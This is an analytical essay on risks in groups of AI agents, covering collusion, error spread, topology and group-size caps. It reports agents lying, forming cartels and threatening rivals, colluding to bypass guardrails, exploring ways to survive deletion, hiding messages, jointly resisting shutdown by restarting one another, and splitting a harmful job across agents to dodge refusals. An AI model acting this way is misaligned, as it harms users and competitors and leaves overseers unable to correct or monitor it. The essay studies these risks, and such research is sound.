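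Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose four sellers buy an item at 10, and 100 customers will each pay up to 20. If all four charge 20 and split the customers evenly, each earns 250 per round. A seller that drops to 19 takes every customer and earns 900 that round, but if the others then cut their prices to 10, nobody earns anything afterwards. By the fourth round, the seller would have earned more by staying at 20. With eight sellers, each earns only 125 per round, so staying at 20 doesn't earn more until the eighth round. A cap on the number of agents in a market could therefore make collusion easier.

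Anthropic's game already had a fixed set of agents, and deleting the private channel didn't isolate them, because they still shared the public price list. Removing that list as well would make it harder for sellers to match prices, but also harder for customers to compare them.

Changing how agents are trained may achieve more than changing the composition of the group. Anderson recounts that in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run vending machines, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When it left that training out for its model Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

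### Simulated towns

Most experiments on groups of agents last minutes or hours. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a simulated town where agents interact for much longer, long enough for slow changes in their behaviour to build up. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells agent systems to businesses and has used its results to argue for stronger guardrails.

In its first study, from May 2026, Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days under the same rules. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed several. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the town running Grok lost all ten agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, but with little violence. The Gemini town kept all ten despite conflict and property damage, and the mixed town kept three. Verdict, a business news site, reported that Claude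 agents followed the rules among themselves but broke them in the mixed town.

All five towns were about the size that Davenport thinks people can follow, so the number of agents can't explain why the towns turned out so differently. The choice of models probably mattered a great deal, but each combination was tried in only one town, so chance may account for some of the difference. Nothing enforced the rules in any town, so the study can't show whether the same ten agents would have behaved better if software had blocked theft and arson.

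Emergence AI published a second study in September 2026. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that the study ran eight simulations and that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, describes seven identical towns, each running a different model for 16 days.

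The researchers introduced shocks such as phishing messages and false information. In one simulation, agents accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When it looked as though people might end the experiment, agents explored ways to survive deletion. *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that in some towns, up to half of the messages were unreadable to people. Such shorthand may just save effort rather than hide something, but 华尔街见闻 reports that the agents also tried to conceal their activities.

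Keeping the list of residents unchanged would not have addressed any of this. The fixed message formats that Hyland and colleagues propose would at least make private shorthand easier to spot. Requiring agents to confirm claims with an outside source before a vote might have saved the agent that the others voted to kill.

### The flash crash of 2010

Programs far simpler than language models can also produce results that none of their owners wanted. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

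That September, the two US market regulators published a joint report on the crash. A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster into a market with few real buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

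*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash didn't depend on any of their programs malfunctioning. US prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to the fall.

The selling program was fully specified, so anyone who knew the previous minute's volume could work out how much it would try to sell. But its owner had no list of the other programs in the market, and a complete list would have required closing the market to newcomers. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall, and prices then steadied and began to rise. A price limit in the selling program would also have weakened the loop, and its owner could have set one without knowing who else was trading.

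### Moltbook, an open population

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Anyone could register an agent, and many of those that joined ran on OpenClaw. Within days, posts in which agents founded religions or declared hostility to humanity had attracted attention around the world. Many readers took these posts as a sign of what agents do when people leave them alone.

People were behind much of it. The security company Wiz found that the forum's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not check whether an "agent" was a program. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an unprompted agent tends to post on a regular schedule, and a person's prompts disturb that pattern. By this measure, people had influenced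 more than a third of the accounts that posted often enough to classify, and many others were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence and can miss some human influence. For example, if someone tells an agent just once to preach a new religion and then leaves it alone, that instruction won't disturb the agent's schedule.

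Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that Moltbook's agents, despite the forum's size, barely adapted to those they interacted with and formed no lasting consensus. The 24 agents in the naming game, by contrast, agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. They were rewarded for matching a partner and had a record of recent games, and these may do more to produce a convention than a large or open membership does.

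A rule that allowed only specified groups of agents would have ruled out Moltbook. A public record of who owned each account and which posts a person had prompted would have corrected most of the misunderstanding while leaving the forum open.

### Well-behaved agents in unruly groups

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act in accordance with human values, and developers mostly align one model at a time. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that this work can't predict. They expect such swarms because a collection of aligned agents may not form an aligned group, and because no environment will contain only aligned agents.

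Bariach and Law illustrate the problem with 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and bring home the only catch. Turning back costs the 90 boats a day's income, so fewer may do it next time. Among people, law and reputation can offset that cost, but agents don't yet have good equivalents. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as in the alignment of individual models.

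The fishing story supports only the claim about mixed populations, since ten of the boats ignore the warning. The claim about aligned agents requires an example in which every agent behaves well. Suppose the furniture company's coder and checker each shut down whenever a person tells them to, but also restart any colleague that has stopped, so that the weekly report gets finished. If a person stops either agent, the other restarts it. Both agents obey every order, yet nobody can stop the pair by giving one order at a time. Anderson cites a proof of concept for this worry by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents may each accept correction and still resist it as a group.

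Safeguards on single agents can fail in a similar way. People have split a harmful job into parts that look harmless and given each part to a separate agent, so that no agent had reason to refuse. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) extends the concern to whole sectors, such as an electricity market in which trading agents copy one another and make prices swing. Its scenarios are invented, so they show how such failures could happen but not how often they do.

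But openness can't be the only cause of these problems, because several appear in small, closed groups. Anthropic's agents fought over a program in groups of three and coordinated prices in groups of three to eight, and the collective bias in the naming game appeared in populations of 24 identical agents. A company that closes its systems to new members would still have to test for all three problems.

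Openness can still make matters worse, most obviously by letting in agents that ignore the rules. Anderson also expects groups that form on their own to have more ambitious goals than their members. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. Both mechanisms require agents to recruit others or form new groups, which an enforced specification would prevent. There is little evidence for either mechanism so far, and Anderson acknowledges that the agents in the July 2026 incident kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their tests.

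Agents in a specified group can also interact with agents outside it. A shop can list its own pricing agents, but it has no control over its competitors' agents. If those agents ignore the rules and take the shop's customers, the shop has the same reason to relax its own rules that the 90 boats had for continuing to fish.

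## What more agents add and how errors spread between them

Mistakes can also spread between agents that are all on the list and follow the rules. How far a mistake travels depends on how many agents there are and how they are linked. The amount of useful work the group does depends on the same two things, so a cap on the number of agents can reduce useful work as well as the spread of mistakes.

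### When a group beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of agent group on the same tasks.

| Arrangement | How the agents are linked | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No links | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Each reports to an aggregator, which joins the answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
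| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each agent | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Every agent debates with every other | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct links between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

All five arrangements had the same instructions, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The agents in a group had to share this budget, because otherwise a group might win only by using more computing power. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all weaker than today's best, on six sets of tasks. Nine models in five arrangements make 45 configurations per set, but one model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 40 for each of those. The total was 260 configurations (4 × 45 + 2 × 40).

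On average, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised group 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent agents 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Every kind of group did at least 39% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft. Differences were smaller on office tasks (from −11% to +6%) and software repair (from −15% to −2%).

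The financial questions could be divided among agents, with one reading regulatory news, another searching company filings and a third looking at operations. PlanCraft tasks can't be divided this way because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third do the crafting. Their messages to each other used up budget that the single agent used for the task.

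Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on software repair and command-line work. The 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing one fitted coefficient by another, and the coefficient for the number of agents is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strictest statistical test supported a different result, that success rates are higher on tasks that single agents also do well.

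The main comparison used at most four agents, so it is weak evidence about large groups. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, groups running the weaker of two Google models did best with seven, and debating groups running the stronger model did best with fewer. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. The fitted formula, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, gives about 157 turns for a group of ten, although ten is well outside the range of the data behind it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, likewise found that coordination overhead often cancels the benefit, though only two of those papers were mainly about groups.

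### Predicting a group's success

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, and measurements of how the agents coordinated. To cross-validate it, they fitted the formula to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the success rates of the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The R² was 0.373, with a standard deviation of 0.170 across the fifths.

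R² compares the squared errors of a set of predictions with those from guessing the average every time. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. An R² of 0.373 means the formula's typical error is √(1 − 0.373), or about 79%, of the error from guessing the average. If success rates typically differed from their average by 20 percentage points, the formula would typically miss by about 16.

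Nearly all of that modest success came from facts available before any group runs. A short formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measurements and other added terms contributed just 0.013. The short formula also did better than the full one on a standard criterion that penalises extra terms.

The full formula picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability and 20% for a random choice. An engineer could therefore use the full formula to choose between an orchestrator and a debate without knowing how well either would work. Predicting success rates on an entirely new kind of task was harder.

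An R² of 0.373 doesn't mean that groups of agents are inherently unpredictable. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks per configuration, so each success rate measured on them was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and no formula can predict that noise. A better formula might also predict the same results more accurately. The study predicts how often groups succeed, not how often they cause harm.

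### What "17 times the errors" means

The study's most quoted figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no group could have failed even twice as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent agents give wrong answers 17 times as often.

The numbers 17.2 and 4.4 are log-based estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The simple ratios of failure rates are much smaller. Independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, centralised groups 1.01 times and debating groups 0.98 times. Independent agents never see each other's work, so their mistakes can't spread between them. The mistakes reach the final answer because the aggregator doesn't check anything.

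The current version of the study, which covers all six task sets, found no significant link between error amplification and success after controlling for the other measurements (p = 0.658). However, the relationship between the two varied significantly with how well a single agent performed (p = 0.022).

The analysis has only five values for amplification, one for each arrangement, so it can hardly separate amplification from the other differences between the arrangements. It therefore doesn't prove that errors are harmless. Still, the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are not good evidence that an orchestrator makes a group four times safer.

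### When an error grows and when it dies out

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly models how errors spread, using mathematics much like that used for epidemics. The model tracks one false claim through a group of agents, round by round.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sᵢ(t) | The probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t |
| A | A grid of links, where the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if not |
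| β | The probability that reading one affected agent's output makes a reader adopt the claim |
| δ | The probability that an affected agent drops the claim in a given round |
| ρ(A) | The spectral radius of A, a single number for how strongly the links can feed an error back into the group |

An agent relies on the claim in the next round if it already did and hasn't dropped it, or if it didn't and at least one of its sources has now convinced it:

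sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The product (∏) is the probability that every source fails to convince the agent, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeds.

Early on, when few agents are affected, every sᵢ is small, so products of two of them hardly matter. The equation then simplifies to s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t), where s is the list of all the probabilities and I is the identity matrix. Each round multiplies s by the same matrix, so in the long run the error is scaled each round by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, 1 − δ + βρ(A). The error grows if this factor is above 1, that is, if βρ(A) > δ.

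For a group of n agents, ρ(A) is n − 1 when all of them read one another, √(n − 1) for a star, where a hub exchanges messages with every other agent, and 2 for a ring, where each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours. Suppose that β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3.

| Group | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor per round | Early course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, fully linked | 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Dies out |
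| Ten agents, fully linked | 9 | 0.45 | 1.15 | Grows |
| Ten agents in a star | 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Dies out |
| Ring of any size | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Dies out |

In the fully linked group of ten, the expected number of affected agents grows from one to about two after five rounds, since 1.15⁵ ≈ 2. In a ring, the expected number falls by a fifth each round, even with 10,000 agents.

With these values, a fully linked group crosses the threshold at eight agents and a star only at 38. A cap of ten would therefore allow a fully linked group of ten, in which errors grow, and forbid a star of 30, in which they die out. A cap on the number of agents alone is crude, but it still has some use because ρ(A) can never exceed n − 1. If nobody controls the links, a cap of six would keep even the worst arrangement below the threshold in this example.

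Changing how agents behave can limit the spread of errors as much as removing agents or links. If better checking halved β to 0.025, βρ(A) for the fully linked group of ten would fall to 0.225, below the threshold.

### How the model compares with real runs

To test the model, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. They gave one agent a meaningless codeword, recorded which agents repeated it, and fitted β and δ to the average result. The model typically differed from the data by about 3 percentage points for a star and a one-way chain, 4 for a fully linked group, and 7 for a chain with some links back.

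These gaps are small, but Xie and colleagues adjusted two numbers to match only four data points per curve and started each curve from the share observed in the first round. Such a match shows that the model can describe a run that has already happened, but not that anyone could have forecast it. On logs of more realistic tasks with planted false instructions, the typical gap was about 17 points.

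The fitted values are also far from those in the worked example. For the codeword, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ between 0 and 0.025, so agents passed it on readily and almost never dropped it. They had no reason to drop it, since a codeword isn't false. But even in the runs with the highest fitted δ, which used a realistic task, δ was only 0.10 and β was 0.26. With those values, two agents that read each other's work are above the threshold, since their ρ(A) is 1.

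Small groups did fail in this way, so a cap of ten agents, or even four, would not have prevented this. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in groups of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

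The threshold also gives the wrong answer for a one-way chain. Nothing in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) = 0 and the error should die out, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The threshold describes whether an error keeps growing as it circulates, whereas an error in a chain can reach every agent in a single pass, before any of them drops it. This matters in practice because many business systems are pipelines, in which each agent hands its work to the next.

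Where an error starts can matter more than how many agents there are. In a star-shaped system built with the framework LangGraph, an error that began with the hub reached every agent, while one that began with another agent reached 9.7% of them on average. With CrewAI, another framework, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. So a company with an orchestrator at the hub gets much more from checking the orchestrator's claims than from checking any one worker's.

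Two groups of agents connected in the same way can still behave differently. LangGraph and CrewAI each ran four agents in a star, but in the realistic tasks the planted claims reached the final result 99.7% of the time with LangGraph and 42.2% with CrewAI. The fitted β was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how each framework routes and reuses messages, which a list of the agents and their links would not show.

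Xie and colleagues also tried a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back for correction. In one LangGraph test with the same agents and links, the filter's lightest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 18%. βρ(A) was still above δ, so the error was still growing, but too slowly to spread far before the run ended. They call their threshold a heuristic and say it can't guarantee that a system is safe to deploy.

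### How many layers a group should have

Companies often arrange agents in layers, so that helpers summarise their findings for an orchestrator, which may summarise them again for another agent above it. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many findings survive the trip. For N findings and k layers of summary, the expected number that reach the top is

Y = C^k × μ^(k − 1) × N^0.66

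C is the probability that a single finding survives one summary, about 0.571, and μ is the probability that an agent understands the instructions it gets from the layer above, about 0.939. The exponent 0.66 reflects crowding, because an agent given more items uses a smaller share of them. A single agent that reads everything itself has k = 1. Each extra layer multiplies the result by 0.571 × 0.939, or about 0.54, so nearly half the findings disappear.

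Adding layers can still help because an error in the top agent's working text stays there for the whole job, while a helper's text disappears when the helper finishes. Suppose each item that the top agent reads has a 2% chance of being wrong. With 100 findings and one layer, it reads 100 items, of which two are wrong on average. With two layers, it reads ten summaries of ten findings each, of which 0.2 are wrong on average.

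| Layers | Findings that survive | Chance that the top agent reads no error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two layers give the highest product. The best number of layers rises very slowly as the job grows, reaching three for 10,000 findings and four for a million. OpenClaw's default allows five levels of spawned agents, or six layers counting the agent at the top, which would suit a job with about ten billion findings. By this estimate, most users would lose nothing under a much stricter limit on depth.

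The calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings has the same 2% chance of error as a single finding, which Xie and colleagues' results call into question. If helpers passed on every error they met, such a summary would be wrong about 18% of the time, and ten of them would expose the top agent to as many errors as the original 100 findings. Layers protect the top agent only if the helpers catch errors or leave them out. Errors that began with a worker usually stayed local in the LangGraph star, but not in the chains.

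The value of C is uncertain too. He measured it in single research agents, by checking whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn. A result that the agent ignored because it was useless counted as lost, so his estimate of C is probably too low. The estimate of μ comes from real groups of agents, but mostly from one framework.

Layers can also save money, because a single agent has to keep rereading a growing text. According to He's estimate, two layers deliver more findings than one for the same spending once a job involves more than about 400 findings. Few jobs are that large. Of 7,244 sessions with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, only 7.8% created any helpers, and no helper created its own. The first helper usually appeared early in a session and was slightly less likely to appear as the agent's working text filled up. Asking users to approve a list of helpers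 near the start would therefore interrupt few sessions.

### Topology and the strength of the model

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the way agents are connected, or their topology, determines whether a group is safe, however large or well aligned its models are. They had four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, assess 5,760 invented loan applications. In one design, each agent read the opinions of those before it and the last one decided. In another, the four agents assessed the applications separately and a fifth combined their views.

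When the agents worked in sequence, their order strongly affected how many loans were approved. With the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the share of loans approved varied by 59 percentage points across the possible orders. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first. The agents, instructions and applications stayed the same, so order alone must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that a specification should include the order in which agents act.

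It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't matter. For large models, with about 70 billion parameters, the range fell to about 21 points. Bajaj and colleagues also give lower figures for both model sizes. The range shrinks by at least half in both sets of figures, but they write that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink with scale.

The design with a judge shows the same thing more clearly. With the smallest model, it approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit, so it screened out almost no one. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the same links between agents, it distinguished better between the two groups, approving 90% of applicants with good credit and 75% of those with poor credit.

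The paper's best argument against relying on larger models is that agents running them agree too readily. When agents acted in sequence, those running small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Those running large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Some of that agreement may arise because better models reach the same judgement independently. But the order of the agents still changed the outcome, so later agents must sometimes have followed an earlier one when they would have decided differently alone.

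Kim and colleagues' results also count against the strong claim. Stronger models did better in every arrangement, and a model's ability significantly predicted success. Anthropic's experiment with three agents working on one program is further evidence against it, because the topology stayed the same but agents running the newest model usually reached a truce and those running older models usually didn't. These results suggest that an approval should cover a particular combination of models and links, and that changing either calls for a new test.

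### What a cap would forgo

A cap of ten agents would barely hinder most current work. Few coding sessions use even one helper, and the best group size in Kim and colleagues' tests was seven or fewer. The cap would hinder a small number of very large projects, of which the Navier–Stokes proof is the best example.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether smooth motion can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a computer-checkable version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* reports that the agents tried different approaches, exchanged intermediate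 findings and generated 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. Ten agents of the same kind would need about ten years to do as much. They might not need to do as much, because many of the 10,000 probably repeated each other's work or followed ideas that led nowhere. We can't tell from one successful run how many agents were necessary. Still, a cap on the number of agents would have made the work take much longer than 88 hours.

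Kim and colleagues' comparison at equal budgets is the right test of whether coordination makes better use of a fixed amount of computing, but it leaves out a large group's ability to use more computing in the same time. A single agent has to take most of its steps one after another, so it can't usefully spend millions of dollars in four days, as a large group can. When speed matters and money is plentiful, a group may be worth using even if it wastes most of its effort.

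A few stronger agents could replace many weaker ones if each attempt had a much better chance of success. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For ten agents, that probability is only 0.1% if each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance, but 65% if each has a 1 in 10 chance. To match the 10,000 weaker agents, each of the ten would therefore have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed per attempt.

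Progress of that kind does happen, and a problem that needs many agents this year may need only one next year. But researchers will then use many of the new agents on harder problems, so a cap would still hold back work on the hardest problems AI can solve. According to Axios, OpenAI said its agents already ran on a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and it still used 10,000 of them. Making each agent much stronger also increases the danger that Hyland and colleagues want to avoid with bounded agents.

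Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, doubt that a single strong agent can replace a varied group. They argue from the history and philosophy of science that varied groups search more widely, pursue unpopular ideas for longer, and can have some members check carefully while others make bold guesses. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, and it turned out to be right.

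This argument supports using varied agents more than using many of them. Of Anthropic's 30 agents, 18 chose the same name, which suggests that ten thousand copies of one model may think too much alike to provide that variety. Ten agents built on different models might search more widely than a hundred copies of one model, although Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models. In a small test on web research, centralised groups with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups in which every agent ran the strong model. Web research may not need the kind of variety that Singer and Garzino Demo have in mind, and nobody has run the same comparison on a problem like Navier–Stokes.

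They also favour semi-independent clusters, because closely linked groups tend to settle on an idea too soon. This suggests a compromise between a cap and an unlimited swarm. OpenAI could have split its agents into 1,000 groups of ten, with no links between the groups, and had people carry promising results between them. Each group would stay within a cap of ten, and a mistake in one could reach the others only through a person.

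The drawback would be slower communication. If people spent one minute on each of the 2.7 million messages, the work would take 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years for one person working full time. They would have to pass on only a small selection, and could easily overlook a result that another group needed.

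## Predicting a group from measurements of its members

Xie and colleagues fitted their model of spreading errors to runs that had already happened. With language models, researchers can also try to forecast a run before it happens, in a way that is rarely possible with people. They can put a single agent in a chosen situation, ask it the same question hundreds of times and count the answers. If they do this for every situation the agent could meet in a group, they may be able to calculate what the group will do without running it.

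### From one agent to many

Researchers first decide which features of a situation to vary, such as how many of an agent's contacts have shared a post. They write a prompt for each version, send it to the model a few hundred times, and record how often the agent acts. The agent's response curve is a plot of these frequencies against the situation.

The researchers then put the curve into a mean-field theory, a method from physics that treats every agent as if it reacted to typical surroundings. This lets one or a few equations describe thousands of interacting agents. To check the forecast, they run the whole group with a language model making every decision and compare the outcome with the forecast.

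Suppose that a share x₀ of a large group always acts, and that each of the others acts with probability 3x² − 2x³ when a share x has acted. An agent of this second kind acts about 3% of the time when a tenth of the group has acted, 50% when half has, and 97% when nine tenths have. The share after the next round is

x(next) = x₀ + (1 − x₀)(3x² − 2x³)

If 10% of the group starts, the share that has acted rises to 12.5%, 13.9% and 14.7% over the first three rounds. The increases keep shrinking, and the share settles at 16.7%, where the formula's output equals its input. If 12% starts, the share passes a quarter in round 10 and half in round 25, and exceeds 99% by round 31.

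The equation gives the tipping point between these outcomes. The group stops changing when x(next) = x, and x = 1 always satisfies this. Dividing out that solution leaves (1 − x₀)(1 + x − 2x²) = 1. The second bracket has a maximum of 9/8, at x = 1/4, so there is another stopping point only if 1 − x₀ is at least 8/9. The tipping point is therefore x₀ = 1/9, or 11.1%, and with a larger seed the spread continues until everyone has acted.

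This jump is emergent behaviour, since each agent's response changes smoothly, but anyone who has the curve can calculate where it occurs. Near that point, a small change in the number of starters can greatly change the forecast. In a group of 1,000, the equation gives a final count of about 220 for 110 starters and 1,000 for 112. A small error in the measured curve could make as large a difference, as could chance in a real group.

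### Posts spreading through a network

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) tested the method on a simulated social network of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small model. Each agent's prompt gave it the role of a social media user trying to maximise engagement. The agent was shown a post and told how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, then decided whether to share it. The agents had no memory of earlier decisions.

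Each run started with a random set of agents that had already shared the post. The other agents decided whether to share it each time more of their contacts did, and they could not take back a share. The run ended when a round produced no new shares.

The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and a right to own a gun. The agents were connected in three kinds of network. Two were random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had far more, up to 155.

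To measure the response curve, Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times about each combination of the number of contacts and the number who had shared the post. The proportion of contacts that had shared was not enough to predict the answer. When two of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

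Sharing rates varied most from post to post among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun post and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others.

Since an agent gets a new chance to share with each new sharer among its contacts, the forecast needs the probability that it has shared by a given point. If an agent shares with probability 0.2 after the first contact and 0.3 after the second, the probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The theory then solves an equation of the same form as in the toy case:

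q = x₀ + (1 − x₀) Σₖ wₖA(k, q)

Here q is the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared, and wₖ is the proportion of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when each of its other contacts has shared with probability q.

The forecasts closely matched the full simulations for all four posts on all three networks, including the seed size at which a post suddenly began to spread widely. On the network with hubs, the seed needed to reach half the agents ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post. The clearest discrepancy was that the police post spread slightly earlier than forecast.

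Baumann and Starnini then repeated the forecasts with a single curve, averaged over all numbers of contacts, so that 2 sharers among 10 contacts counted the same as 20 among 100. On the network with hubs, these forecasts predicted that every post would take off from a seed of 1% or less, but the correct figure was between 4% and 13%. The average gave each number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the average, although they made up only 11% of the network. These agents are persuaded to share when a smaller proportion of their contacts have shared.

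Weighting the curve by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the average error across posts and networks from 14 percentage points to 9. No fixed correction would remove the remaining error, because predictions can be too high or too low. On the sparsest network, the single curve failed to predict the gun post's spread from a seed of about 1.6% of the agents to 73%.

Using a curve from one large group gave even worse predictions. Baumann and Starnini applied the responses of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. Every post spread widely from a seed of 0.5% when they matched agents by the proportion of sharers, but hardly any post spread when they matched them by the number of sharers.

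The successful forecasts are not very surprising, because the measurements used the same prompts as the simulation and each decision depended only on the post and the two numbers in the prompt. Baumann and Starnini also say that agreement was to be expected. Their experiment is better evidence of how badly a forecast can fail when it leaves out one thing the agents respond to. It covers only one model, one prompt and artificial networks.

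The method also requires many queries. Measuring the curve took about two million per post, enough for more than 300 full runs on the network with hubs. Each run involves at most about 6,000 decisions, since 1,000 agents have about six contacts each and decide at most once per contact. Measuring the curve makes sense for someone who wants to compare many networks or can't safely run the group at all.

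### How group size changes the forecast

The number of agents can also change how strongly each one follows the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of all the others and their choices between two meaningless options, then asked it to choose. The agents had no memory. If m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, the probability that an agent picks the first option is approximately

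P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it ignores the others and picks at random. The formula fitted every model tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In the mean-field theory, the group settles where m = tanh(βm). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If β is 1.5, m settles at about 0.86, so 93% of agents choose one option and 7% the other. The last few agents join the majority only through a chance fluctuation, which happens quickly if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. That threshold is about 1.2 for ten agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

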